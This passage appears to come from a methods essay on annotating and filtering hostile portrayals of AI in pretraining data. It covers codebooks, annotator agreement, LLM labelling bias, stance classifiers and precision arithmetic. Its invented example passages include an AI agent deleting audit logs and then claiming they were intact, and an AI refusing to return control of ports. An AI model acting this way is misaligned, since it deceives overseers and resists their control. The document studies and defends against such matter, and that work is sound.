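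High agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a model's labels will match theirs. On the Icelandic comments, GPT-4o mini matched the volunteers' consensus on sentiment with a kappa of 0.59, close to the volunteers' own alpha of 0.64. On sympathy, the volunteers' alpha was 0.83, but the model's kappa with their consensus was only 0.24. The volunteers evidently shared an idea of sympathy that the model's labels didn't reflect. Similarly, a developer could write a clear codebook for hostile AI that people apply consistently but a model applies differently.

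Models can also flag too many texts. In the stigma study's final set of 470 texts, 19% were stigmatising according to the agreed labels. GPT-5.5 flagged about 57% when given only the question. Precision ranged from 27% to 40% across four models and five prompts. The false positives were often texts that were negative without being stigmatising, such as a question about whether cannabis can cause schizophrenia. A model could similarly mislabel a sober discussion of AI risk as hostile.

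Adding examples and the annotators' decision rule to a bare definition reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 102 to 47, but raised the number of stigmatising texts it missed, out of 87, from 40 to 56. On average, the models mislabelled 24% of the texts that the human annotators had found easy and 51% of those they had found hard. Some apparent model errors are therefore on texts that the annotators had disagreed about themselves.

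The choice of model can affect labels nearly as much as the difference a researcher wants to measure. Piper and Pearman recorded whether each model, GPT-4o or Gemini, gave an article a keyword that suggests caution, such as "risk", "safety" or "trust". Their regression implies that, with the first of eight prompts, Gemini would label about 65% of North American articles as cautionary and GPT-4o about 48%. Gemini would label about 46% of articles from Chinese newspapers as cautionary. The gap between models is therefore about 17 percentage points, close to the 19-point gap between regions. The researchers could detect this difference and allow for it only because both models labelled every article.

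A language model that labels text about AI may also have a stake in the subject, or at least a habit of speaking well of it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested eleven models on advice and estimates. The models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10%. The models also included AI in 75% of their top-five lists of things such as careers and investments, usually in first place. The paper cites a separate survey in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people did toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

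None of this shows that models mislabel text about AI. A model biased in favour of AI might fail to flag a fictional machine's bad behaviour, or it might flag mild criticism as hostile.

The wording of the instructions could also bias the labels. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. The study measured the models' own opinions rather than how they labeled other people's text, but a codebook that refers to "rogue AI" might still produce different labels from one that refers to "systems acting against instructions".

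A researcher could adapt the job-title swap to test directly for bias. They could take 200 passages in which a machine acts against people and make three copies of each, changing only the machine's name to Claude, ChatGPT or an invented name. The correct label is the same for all copies of a passage, so any consistent difference between names would be bias. The test would matter most for a company that uses its own model to decide which stories about that model to remove.

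## A codebook that asks several questions

Two annotators can both answer "no" to "Is this a hostile AI portrayal?" for conflicting reasons. One may think that a fictional computer doesn't count, while the other thinks that it would count if it appeared for longer than a sentence. They would then disagree about a document in which a hostile fictional computer appears at length. A codebook can reveal such disagreements if it has a separate question for each point and a fixed rule for turning the answers into a label.

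### Six questions

An annotator answers these questions for one document, or for one training window of a long document. If the text contains several hostile acts, the annotator considers only the most serious one. A "no" to question 1 or 2 ends the task, so most web pages need only one or two answers.

| | Question | Answers | Decision rule | Answer "unclear" if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is an AI system an agent in the text? | Yes, no | Yes if the text presents a machine or program as choosing what it does | The text doesn't reveal whether the one acting is a machine |
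| 2 | Does it act against people or intend to? | Yes, no | Yes if the text describes harm, deceit or resistance to control that the system chose or accepted. Calling AI dangerous is not enough | The harm could be a choice or a malfunction |
| 3 | Is the passage fiction? | Fiction, not fiction | Fiction if the author invites readers to imagine the events. A plot summary is not fiction | It could be a story or a sincere account |
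| 4 | What status has the event? | Happened, alleged, test, predicted, possible, invented | Use the status that the text gives it and ignore outside knowledge. Events in a film are "invented", even in a review | The text supports two of these answers |
| 5 | What does the author commit to? | Asserts, passes on, rejects, nothing | "Asserts" means telling readers, in the author's own voice, that the act happened or will happen. Stories, accounts of stories and mere possibilities get "nothing", unless the author rejects them | The words would suit a sincere claim or a joke |
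| 6 | How much of the document is involved? | Passing, part, most | "Passing" is up to two sentences, and "most" is over half | The text breaks off during the act |

The last column is there because annotators misuse a leftover category when told only to choose it if nothing else fits. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found this fault in a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Its "Other" category covered events that were "not easily categorized", and a Llama model put more than half of them elsewhere, most often under assassination. Tai and Li rewrote the entry to state when "Other" applies, such as when a report has too little information about the attacker and the target. They also restricted "assassination" to victims who were deliberately singled out. On held-out documents, the model's F1 score for "Other", which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

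Here are the six questions applied to eight invented passages. Each passage is a short excerpt from a longer document, and the answer to question 6 is based on the whole document.

| | Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The lift chatted to the inspector all the way down. It knew that the basement had flooded." (short story) | Yes | Yes | Fiction | Invented | Nothing | Most |
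| B | "In episode three the greenhouse computer locks the botanists in and turns off the heating. The acting is poor." (review) | Yes | Yes | Not fiction | Invented | Nothing | Part |
| C | "On 9 June our scheduling agent deleted the audit logs against instructions, then told us they were intact." (company report) | Yes | Yes | Not fiction | Happened | Asserts | Most |
| D | "The union says the warehouse system chose to hide injuries from inspectors. The company denies it." (article about a strike) | Yes | Yes | Not fiction | Alleged | Passes on | Passing |
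| E | "By 2031 an AI will run the ports, and when we ask for them back it will refuse." (opinion column) | Yes | Yes | Not fiction | Predicted | Asserts | Part |
| F | "In the professor's scenario, an AI seizes the power stations and freezes Norway. Norway's power stations don't work like that." (blog) | Yes | Yes | Not fiction | Possible | Rejects | Part |
| G | "The benefits formula cut off 400 families. Ministers knew within a week." (news) | No | – | – | – | – | – |
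| H | "The car won't let me out. It says this is for my own good." (forum post) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Most |

### Two final labels from the same answers

Suppose a developer wants to remove accounts of treacherous AI from a corpus but keep the factual record. The developer could remove a document if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are "yes" and the answer to question 6 is "part" or "most". The rule would exempt such a document if the event happened, is alleged or took place in a test, but not if the event's status is unclear.

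A researcher wants to count how often writers claim that AI systems have turned on people or will do so. The researcher would count a passage of any length if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are "yes" and the answer to question 5 is "asserts".

| Passage | Remove? | Count? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the lift | Yes | No |
| B: the greenhouse | Yes | No |
| C: the audit logs | No | Yes |
| D: the warehouse | No | No |
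| E: the ports | Yes | Yes |
| F: Norway | Yes | No |
| G: the benefits formula | No | No |
| H: the car | Yes | Unclear |

The two rules give opposite results for half of the passages, even though the answers are the same. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends this approach for hate speech, with five components that a project combines to suit its task. Neither rule uses question 3, so a project with only these two purposes should drop it, but a developer who wants to down-weight stories would need it.

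The researcher can't settle whether the trapped driver is joking, but can report a range. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose counting every unclear text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". Here the count is two or three of the eight passages, or 25% to 38%. They warn that forcing unclear cases into one category, such as scoring them all as zero, may raise agreement but lower validity.

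### One policy or many opinions

A team also has to decide whether it wants its annotators' opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one stated policy, whatever they think of it. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgements, and the project treats their disagreements as data.

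To illustrate the contrast, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for the group that gave personal opinions, 0.78 for the group that followed detailed guidelines, and 0.15 for the group that had only a short definition. The last group apparently fell back on their own views, and annotators given a one-sentence definition of hostile AI might well do the same.

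Prescriptive annotation is the better choice for a removal filter. The developer needs similar documents to get similar labels, and outsiders can read the policy and object to it. But the labels don't record the annotators' own objections. If the policy treats all resistance to control as acting against people, everyone will give that label to the hospital robot that fights off a thief, and kappa will be high even if half of them think the robot was right.

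Descriptive annotation would reveal this, and it suits research on what the public considers hostile. However, the labels don't show why annotators disagree, which could be because they hold different views or because one of them skipped a paragraph. It is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. A majority vote of three annotators would neither measure that spread nor produce a consistent policy.

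A project can mix the two by applying one policy to all six questions and then, for a few hundred documents, also asking "Would you personally call this a hostile portrayal of AI?" If many people's answers differ from the derived label, the policy doesn't match ordinary usage, and the developer should know that before describing the filter to others.

### What splitting a label costs

More questions give annotators more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree on each of four independent questions 90% of the time, they agree on all four only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Agreement on the final label falls less than this, because two annotators who both answer "no" to question 1 assign the same label regardless of their other answers. Among the flagged documents, however, the full drop in agreement applies.

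Suppose that a rule flags a document only if all four answers are "yes", and that each annotator says "yes" to each question half of the time. Both then say "yes" to a given question 45% of the time, so

share that each annotator flags = 0.5⁴ = 6.25%

share that both flag = 0.45⁴ ≈ 4.10%

The two annotators agree on the final label for about 96% of documents, but the second confirms only 66% (4.10/6.25) of the first one's flags. Kappa is 0.80 on each question and 0.63 on the final label. If the rule used only two of the questions, the second annotator would confirm 81% of the flags. The loss of agreement is probably smaller in practice, because a confusing passage tends to cause several disagreements at once.

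Something similar seems to have happened in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020), which turned European criminal law on incitement into a decision tree. Annotators decide whether a post targets a protected group and whether it incites hatred or violence. In a trial on made-up German posts, laypeople who used such a scheme agreed more with each other and with public prosecutors than laypeople who read the statute and judged directly. But on the full set of 1,000 posts, two laypeople had a kappa of 0.53 on the group, 0.56 on the conduct, and only 0.33 on whether the post was punishable. The researchers attribute the drop to people agreeing on the facts but disagreeing on the interpretation. I think much of it comes from combining the first two labels, since the third follows from them by rule.

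Other studies have compared agreement under a simple label or codebook with agreement under a fuller one. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020), one group of annotators gave each newspaper comment a single hate-speech label. Another group answered questions about the comment's attitude, target and means of expression, and the researchers derived the label from the answers. Nakamura and colleagues revised a codebook for one political science task, adding clearer definitions, exclusions and rules for mixed cases.

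| Source | First version | Fuller version | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimakopoulos and colleagues | One label | Several questions | Fleiss' κ 0.54 → 0.69 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Short definition | Detailed guidelines | Fleiss' κ 0.15 → 0.78 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Basic codebook | Revised codebook | Krippendorff's α 0.27 → 0.64 |

Only the first row tests splitting a label, and that test used 15 comments and 12 people per group. The last row may overstate how much the revision helped, because the three coders had written both the paper and the new rules, and they were labelling the same 100 texts for a second time.

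Splitting a label into several questions doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers replaced disputed labels for court rulings and parliamentary reports with factual questions. Two annotators still arrived at the same label for only 6 of 10 rulings (a kappa of 0.42) and 9 of 12 items from the reports (0.50).

Separate answers are useful even then, because a team can see which question causes the disagreement. Assimakopoulos and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on a comment's attitude and target but much less on how it expressed a negative attitude, for example through sarcasm or stereotyping. Some also admitted being tempted to call a comment negative because it contradicted their own views. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they relied on, so that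 anyone can trace a disputed label to a rule. If a hostile-AI team found that most disputes concerned the author's commitment, it could leave that question out of the removal rule.

Asking factual questions can also produce a different verdict from asking directly whether something breaks a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Some participants judged whether an item broke the rule. Others never saw the rule and only said whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content. The researchers counted any such feature as a violation. This indirect method produced more violations in all four settings. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Telling participants about the setting did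 not remove it.

Annotators might likewise agree that a robot in a children's book deceives its owner, but not call the book a hostile portrayal of AI if asked directly. A developer who thinks that models learn from whatever a text shows may still prefer the derived label. The gap between derived and direct labels could also be smaller for hostile AI, or reversed, because the removal rule needs several conditions to hold at once, whereas one feature out of three was enough to break Balagopalan and colleagues' rules.

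### Whether language models follow long codebooks

More detailed instructions usually help a language model apply a codebook. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify what one political actor did to another. Average F1 over 15 categories was 0.46 with category names alone and 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Some of those rules resemble question 4. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one as yielding.

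However, the models did not follow the codebook reliably. When the researchers reversed the order of its entries, 21% of the answers changed, although accuracy barely moved. An earlier system, which compared each text with short handwritten statements and combined the results in a decision tree, scored 0.82. That is some evidence for breaking a task into small questions, but the system's designers built the tree for this particular task.

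In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether models follow a codebook's rules. They added a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should drop the category only when both additions are present. The two small models they tried did poorly. In preliminary experiments, asking about one category at a time was no more accurate than supplying the whole codebook, so splitting up the prompt won't necessarily fix the problem.

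A model's existing idea of a concept can also be hard to correct. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on toxic language. Definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts corrected only 35% of the errors the models had made without them. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different dataset, the models changed their labels, but their reported confidence did not fall. A model with a firm idea of "evil AI" could therefore misapply a hostile-AI codebook without any warning in its confidence scores.

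Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the revised codebook improved the results of most of the recent models, several of which came close to human agreement, but two older small models got worse. A developer can easily repeat the tests on any new model by reversing the questions or adding an absurd exclusion.

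### Piloting the codebook

*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that when a codebook's definition is incomplete, neither a more accurate model nor later statistical correction removes the resulting bias. A pilot is meant to find gaps in the definition before the main labelling begins.

1. At least two people label a small random sample without discussing it. Several language models then label more documents, and people read those on which the models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this because the 13 models they tested disagreed most about texts that also divided people.
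2. An adjudicator reviews the disagreements and records a cause for each. Tai and Li use four: the model ignored a clear rule, the human label was wrong or inconsistent, the rule was unclear, or the case needs a new policy decision. They read five to ten documents for each recurring kind of error.
3. The team rewrites only the rules that caused recurring trouble, and refers policy decisions to whoever is responsible for the policy. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes turning disagreements into questions for experts about matters such as a label's necessary conditions, exclusions and edge cases. Some of the questions can present an invented scenario that isolates the problem. For hostile AI, one of these might be: "A robot refuses to switch itself off because a patient would die. Is it acting against people?"
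4. Annotators label a fresh sample with the finished codebook, and the team reports agreement on that sample alone.

The last step matters because a team that has argued over the same documents for a month will agree about them regardless of the codebook. If the team adds likely examples because the label is rare, it should report agreement on them separately.

The people who label the fresh sample should preferably be new to the project. Tai and Li cite a codebook for how politicians claim credit for European decisions. The original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled some cases in conversation without writing the answers down. A language model would also have only the written codebook.

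The team should also run the final test on the model that will do the labelling. Tai and Li wrote one revision of the credit codebook to fix errors that Google's Gemma made on one category. The revision raised Gemma's F1 on that category by 0.04, but lowered Llama's by 0.03 on the same category and by 0.05 on a neighbouring one.

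## Classifier accuracy and precision at web scale

A codebook that works on a few hundred documents is useful for filtering only if a program can apply it to hundreds of millions. Two kinds of existing program suggest how accurate that might be. Stance detectors perform a task close to labelling negative stance toward AI, but researchers have mostly tested them on short posts. Pretraining filters have run over entire corpora, but they detect subjects such as biological weapons, which are easier to recognise than attitudes.

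### What stance detectors achieve

Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, describe the competition that gave the task its standard form. Nineteen teams wrote programs to classify English tweets as for, against or neither toward one of five targets, such as atheism or Hillary Clinton, after training on 2,914 labelled examples. The organisers scored them by F1, where P is precision and R is recall:

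F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The organisers scored each system by averaging its F1 scores for "favor" and "against". The best team scored 67.8 out of 100. The organisers' own simple classifier, which used only short sequences of words and letters, scored 69.0. Giving every tweet the most common stance on its target scored 65.2.

Scores fell when the teams had no labelled examples for the target. On tweets about Donald Trump, the best of nine teams scored 56.3 and the runner-up 44.7. Scores also fell when a tweet gave an opinion of something other than the target. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate suggests a low opinion of Trump without mentioning him. For the five original targets, the winning team scored 44.5 on tweets of this kind and 72.5 on tweets that gave an opinion of the target itself.

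Language models now do better than this without any labelled examples. In September 2026, Li, Ning and colleagues tested several on English texts covering 759 targets and on Chinese conversations (*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*). GPT-5.6 averaged an F1 of 78 over the three labels on the English texts and 74 on the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 75 and 72. The best system in the paper that introduced the Chinese test scored 44. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do. Both models scored lower on stance toward a whole claim than toward a noun phrase (71 against 78 for GPT-5.6), which suggests that "AI will escape human control" would be a harder target than "AI".

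Systems in the *StanceEval 2026* competition (Albalawi, Albadi et al., 2026) did better on the less familiar subjects. Teams classified the stance of Arabic tweets on subjects absent from the training data. The top score was 0.90 on women driving, which resembles one of the training subjects, and 0.94 on electric cars and a three-term school year, which don't resemble any. The organisers suspect that the way people argued explains the difference. About 70% of the tweets on the school year opposed it, often bluntly, while the debate on women driving was full of sarcasm and conditional support.

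These scores leave out the answer that matters most on the web, where nearly every page takes no stance on AI. Like the 2016 organisers, Albalawi and colleagues ranked systems on "favor" and "against" alone. But they also published an average over all three labels, from which the F1 for "none" follows. For the winning system on women driving, it is

3 × 0.6646 − 2 × 0.8994 ≈ 0.20

On the other two subjects, the winner's F1 for "none" was 0.76. Only 34 of the tweets on women driving had that label, so the lower figure is imprecise. GPT-5.6 had a milder form of the same weakness on the Chinese conversations. Its F1 was 0.59 for "neutral" and about 0.80 for each of the other labels.

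Implicit stance remains difficult to classify, at least for older models. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) used a language model to rate how much inference each text requires, for instance because it never names its target or assumes background knowledge. Among texts that took a side, stance classification accuracy fell from 76% in the easiest group to 61% in the middle group and 32% in the hardest. The models tended to label easier texts as opposed when they were not, and to label the hardest texts "none". A filter for negative stance built on such a model would flag some harmless, plainly written texts and miss subtle criticism.

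On the 187 hardest tweets, asking the model a plain question gave 58% accuracy. Using examples, retrieved Wikipedia passages or debates between copies of the model did no better. The newest model tested was from the GPT-4o generation, so current models may do somewhat better, but some texts don't contain enough information for any reader to label them reliably.

### Why long web pages are harder

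These benchmarks are easier than web text. The program is given the target in advance, and most of the texts express a stance because organisers search for ones that will. Mohammad and colleagues collected tweets through hashtags used by supporters and opponents, and note that a random tweet rarely reveals a stance on any chosen target. A developer filtering a corpus has to classify the confusing pages too, whereas they excluded tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, which raised average agreement from 73% to 82%.

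Length also makes articles harder to classify. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, labelled 2,000 Korean news articles as supportive, neutral or oppositional toward the issue they covered. With the best ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 66% of the test articles correctly. The researchers point out that journalists avoid stating opinions and convey them through their choice of sources and words, and that an article's headline, opening paragraph and quotations may suggest different stances.

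Lee and colleagues then tried labelling the parts first. A small model judged the stance of the headline, opening, conclusion and quotations, and a larger one used those labels to judge the article. Accuracy rose only to 68%. The best system reached 84% when it was given correct labels for the parts, written by people. Much of the difficulty is therefore in judging the parts, so a developer who splits pages into passages will still need a good passage classifier. The test was also easier than classifying web pages, because Lee and colleagues had excluded straight news and kept analysis and opinion.

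A depiction label doesn't require judging what the author thinks, but the classifier still has to find one hostile scene in a long document and identify the attacker as a machine.

### Filters that have run over pretraining data

The table shows three filters that their developers used on real corpora. The first two remove dangerous text, while the third, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that look educational.

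| Filter | What it looks for | Measured accuracy | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* (EleutherAI) | Biology relevant to weapons | Blocklist alone: precision 44% to 58%, recall 98% | Blocklist alone: 8.4% of pretraining documents. With a classifier: 5.0% of midtraining documents |
| Anthropic's weapons filter | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents | Not published |
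| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | F1 of 0.77 for a Portuguese counterpart | About 92% |

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers containing knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The 6,178 terms that were unusually common in those papers formed a blocklist. Any document containing two or more of them went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. In the midtraining data, the blocklist flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. Creating and running both filters took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

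The blocklist's precision of 44% comes from a test set in which 36% of the documents were positive, so flagging at random would have given a precision of 36%. The precision and recall together imply that the blocklist flagged about 69% of the negatives, yet it flagged only 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. The negatives in the test were mostly biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, whereas the corpus is mostly about other subjects. The precision and false-positive rate from such a test therefore can't predict performance on the web.

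EleutherAI's researchers did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too hard, and they say the filters probably have high false-positive rates. The documents that both stages removed include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short. The filtering still reduced models' accuracy on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons from 53% to about 40%, where guessing gives 25%, with little effect on general ability.

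Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several classifiers for Anthropic's weapons filter. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on synthetic documents that Claude had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples had 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second stage after the small model. This combination slightly increased weapons knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data, while the small classifier alone reduced it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt does.

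Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to random guessing, without significantly reducing other abilities. Chen and colleagues suggest similar filters for research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, and for documents that encourage such behavior. Such a filter would deliberately target safety research, which a filter for hostile portrayals would remove mostly by accident.

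FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), its makers had a Llama model score 450,000 documents for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a lightweight classifier to imitate those scores. Keeping only documents that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), so lowering the cut-off by one point makes the corpus about four times as large. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a cut-off of 3 gave the best average benchmark results.

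A classifier can perform much worse on text unlike its training data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports an F1 of only 0.48 for an English classifier on Portuguese pages. A retrained version reached 0.77, which the paper describes as competitive with the original's performance in English. A hostile-AI classifier trained on news articles might similarly fail on fan fiction.

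A quality filter also changes the base rate for any later filter. FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of text about film, theatre and entertainment than FineWeb does, so the quality filter has probably already removed many plot summaries about murderous robots.

Topic filters work fairly well because a topic affects the wording of a whole text. A paper on phleboviruses uses words that are rare elsewhere, and it is still about phleboviruses whether the author is reporting, quoting or disagreeing. Attitude is harder to classify because it can depend on one "not", on who is speaking, or on a joke. Hostile AI portrayal falls between the two because it combines a topic, AI, with a claim about who did what, namely that the AI chose to act against people.

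### Precision when the label is rare

The inputs to the calculations that follow are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how common hostile AI portrayals are on the web. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose one page in a thousand portrays hostile AI (b = 0.1%) and the classifier finds 90% of those pages. The table shows what the classifier would flag in a billion pages.

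| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900,000 | 99,900 | 90% |

Better recall would hardly help. At a false-positive rate of 1%, finding every hostile page would raise precision only from 8% to 9%.

Benchmark scores can hide a classifier's low precision on web data. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall on a test set that is half positive has an F1 of 0.80, but it wrongly flags 20% of the negatives. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same on the web, and one page in a thousand were hostile, its precision would be 0.4%.

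In practice the false-positive rate on the web would be much lower than on a benchmark, because most pages are recipes, football results and the like, and no sensible classifier would flag them. A first stage can take advantage of this by keeping only pages about AI. Suppose it keeps 2% of all pages and loses none of the hostile ones. Hostile pages then make up 5% of what remains. If the second stage has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%,

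precision = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

Together, the two stages wrongly flag about 0.1% of pages across the whole web. A single classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to match this, whereas the second stage has a rate of 5%.

The gain depends on how selective the first stage is. If it kept 10% of pages, close to the share that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged, hostile pages would make up 1% of the pages kept, and the same second stage would have a precision of 15%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since many of the extra pages would be about electrical transformers and easy to reject. A first stage also limits recall, because the second stage can't recover a story that was discarded when the first stage failed to detect that "Martha" is a computer. If the first stage keeps 95% of the hostile pages and the second stage finds 90% of those,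 overall recall is 86%.

Using two stages also makes a strong model affordable. Li and colleagues paid about 0.13 cents per English text to run GPT-5.6. At that price, labelling all 410 million documents in EleutherAI's pretraining corpus would cost about $530,000, more than the $476,000 computing contract that covered all of *Deep Ignorance*'s pretraining runs. Labelling 2% of them would cost about $11,000. Actual costs would be higher because web documents are longer than the benchmark texts.

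A developer can also combine two classifiers at the second stage. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) takes the higher of two scores for each document, to catch as much unsafe text as possible. If two classifiers like the one above made independent errors, flagging every page that either one flags would raise recall to 99% and lower precision to 35%. Flagging only pages that both flag would give 81% recall and 94% precision. Real classifiers share many of their errors, so the changes would be smaller. Classifiers can also disagree because they measure different things. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared two popular quality classifiers and found that their lists of the top 1,000 web domains had only 368 in common.

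### Measuring precision and recall

Precision is cheap to estimate from a random sample of flagged pages. For a sample of n pages with precision p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 pages and a precision of 49%, the margin of error is 5 percentage points, which is small enough for most decisions. A team that cares about particular kinds of text should sample each kind separately, since 400 random pages might include only a few safety papers.

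Recall takes far more work to measure, because the missed pages are scattered among everything the filter did not flag. In a million pages of the two-stage example, 1,000 are hostile and the filter misses 100 of them, or about one in ten thousand unflagged pages. Finding 100 missed pages by random sampling would mean reading about a million pages, which at a minute each is eight years of full-time work.

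A smaller sample would leave recall uncertain. If a team read 10,000 unflagged pages and found nothing hostile, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in ten thousand unflagged pages are hostile. The filter correctly flags nine in every ten thousand pages, so recall could still be as low as 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%.

Finding misses takes less reading if the team samples pages where they are likely. Among the pages that pass the first stage but not the second, about one in 180 is hostile, so reading 3,600 of them should turn up about 20. This sample tests only the second stage. To check the first, the team needs hostile texts found without the filter, such as a librarian's list of robot novels or suggestions from readers of serial fiction. If the filter flags 170 of 200 such texts, its recall on that collection is 85%. The texts must not come from a keyword search,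 because relying on one was a weakness of Tice and colleagues' labelled set.

Errors in the reference labels distort estimates of both precision and recall, but they affect recall more. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of hostile pages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. On the flagged pages, this would only lower a true precision of 49% to an estimated 46%. On the unflagged pages, a much more careful reviewer who wrongly labeled one page in 200 as hostile would still report about 50 false misses and one real one in a sample of 10,000, so a true recall of 90% would appear to be 15%. Having a second person check every apparent miss corrects this, and is quick when there are only 51. Errors in the other direction make recall look too high, since a reviewer who overlooks subtle portrayals will not notice that the filter missed them too.

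Testing a classifier on labels from the same language model that labelled its training data can also hide errors. EleutherAI used Llama's judgements of web pages both to train its classifier and to test its filters. If Llama mislabelled pandemic news as dangerous biology, the classifier would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. Human labels have limits too, because annotators reject many of each other's flags.

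### Where the wrong flags fall

An average false-positive rate doesn't show which pages a filter wrongly flags. Once a first stage has removed everything unrelated to AI, the most likely false positives are pages that discuss AI misbehaviour without portraying it. Critics, safety researchers and reporters write about systems that deceive, escape or resist shutdown in much the same words as novelists do. EleutherAI's filters made the same kind of error with pandemic news, which shares vocabulary with virology.

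The invented figures below divide the 19,000 pages per million that pass the first stage but contain no hostile portrayal. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%.

| Kind of page | Pages | Share wrongly flagged | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials, product pages and other text | 14,000 | 1% | 140 |
| News | 3,500 | 12% | 420 |
| Criticism and opinion | 1,200 | 20% | 240 |
| Safety research | 300 | 50% | 150 |
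| All | 19,000 | 5% | 950 |

News, criticism and safety research make up about a quarter of these pages and 85% of the wrong flags. If a developer removed every flagged page, the corpus would shrink by less than 0.2%, and ordinary benchmarks would almost certainly not show a difference. But the corpus would lose half of the safety research in the table and a fifth of the criticism. Overall precision is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and a team should report error rates for each kind of page it wants to keep.

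Some of these errors are easy to prevent. A developer can exempt known sources of safety research, or add examples of criticism and research to the classifier's training data as negatives. Exempting whole sites can let hostile portrayals through, because a forum that hosts safety research may also host stories about AI takeovers.

### Acting on uncertain labels

At 49% precision, about half of flags are wrong, so the developer has to choose a response that allows for these errors. The table compares four responses over a million pages, 1,000 of which portray hostile AI. The filter flags 900 of those and 950 others. The last row assumes that the classifier picks out the right passages and that they make up a fifth of each flagged page.

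| Response | Hostile pages left, in effect | Other pages lost, in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged pages | 100 | 950 |
| Keep them at a fifth of their weight | 280 | 760 |
| Tag them | 1,000, of which 900 have a tag | None, but 950 have a wrong tag |
| Cut only the flagged passages | 100 | 190 |

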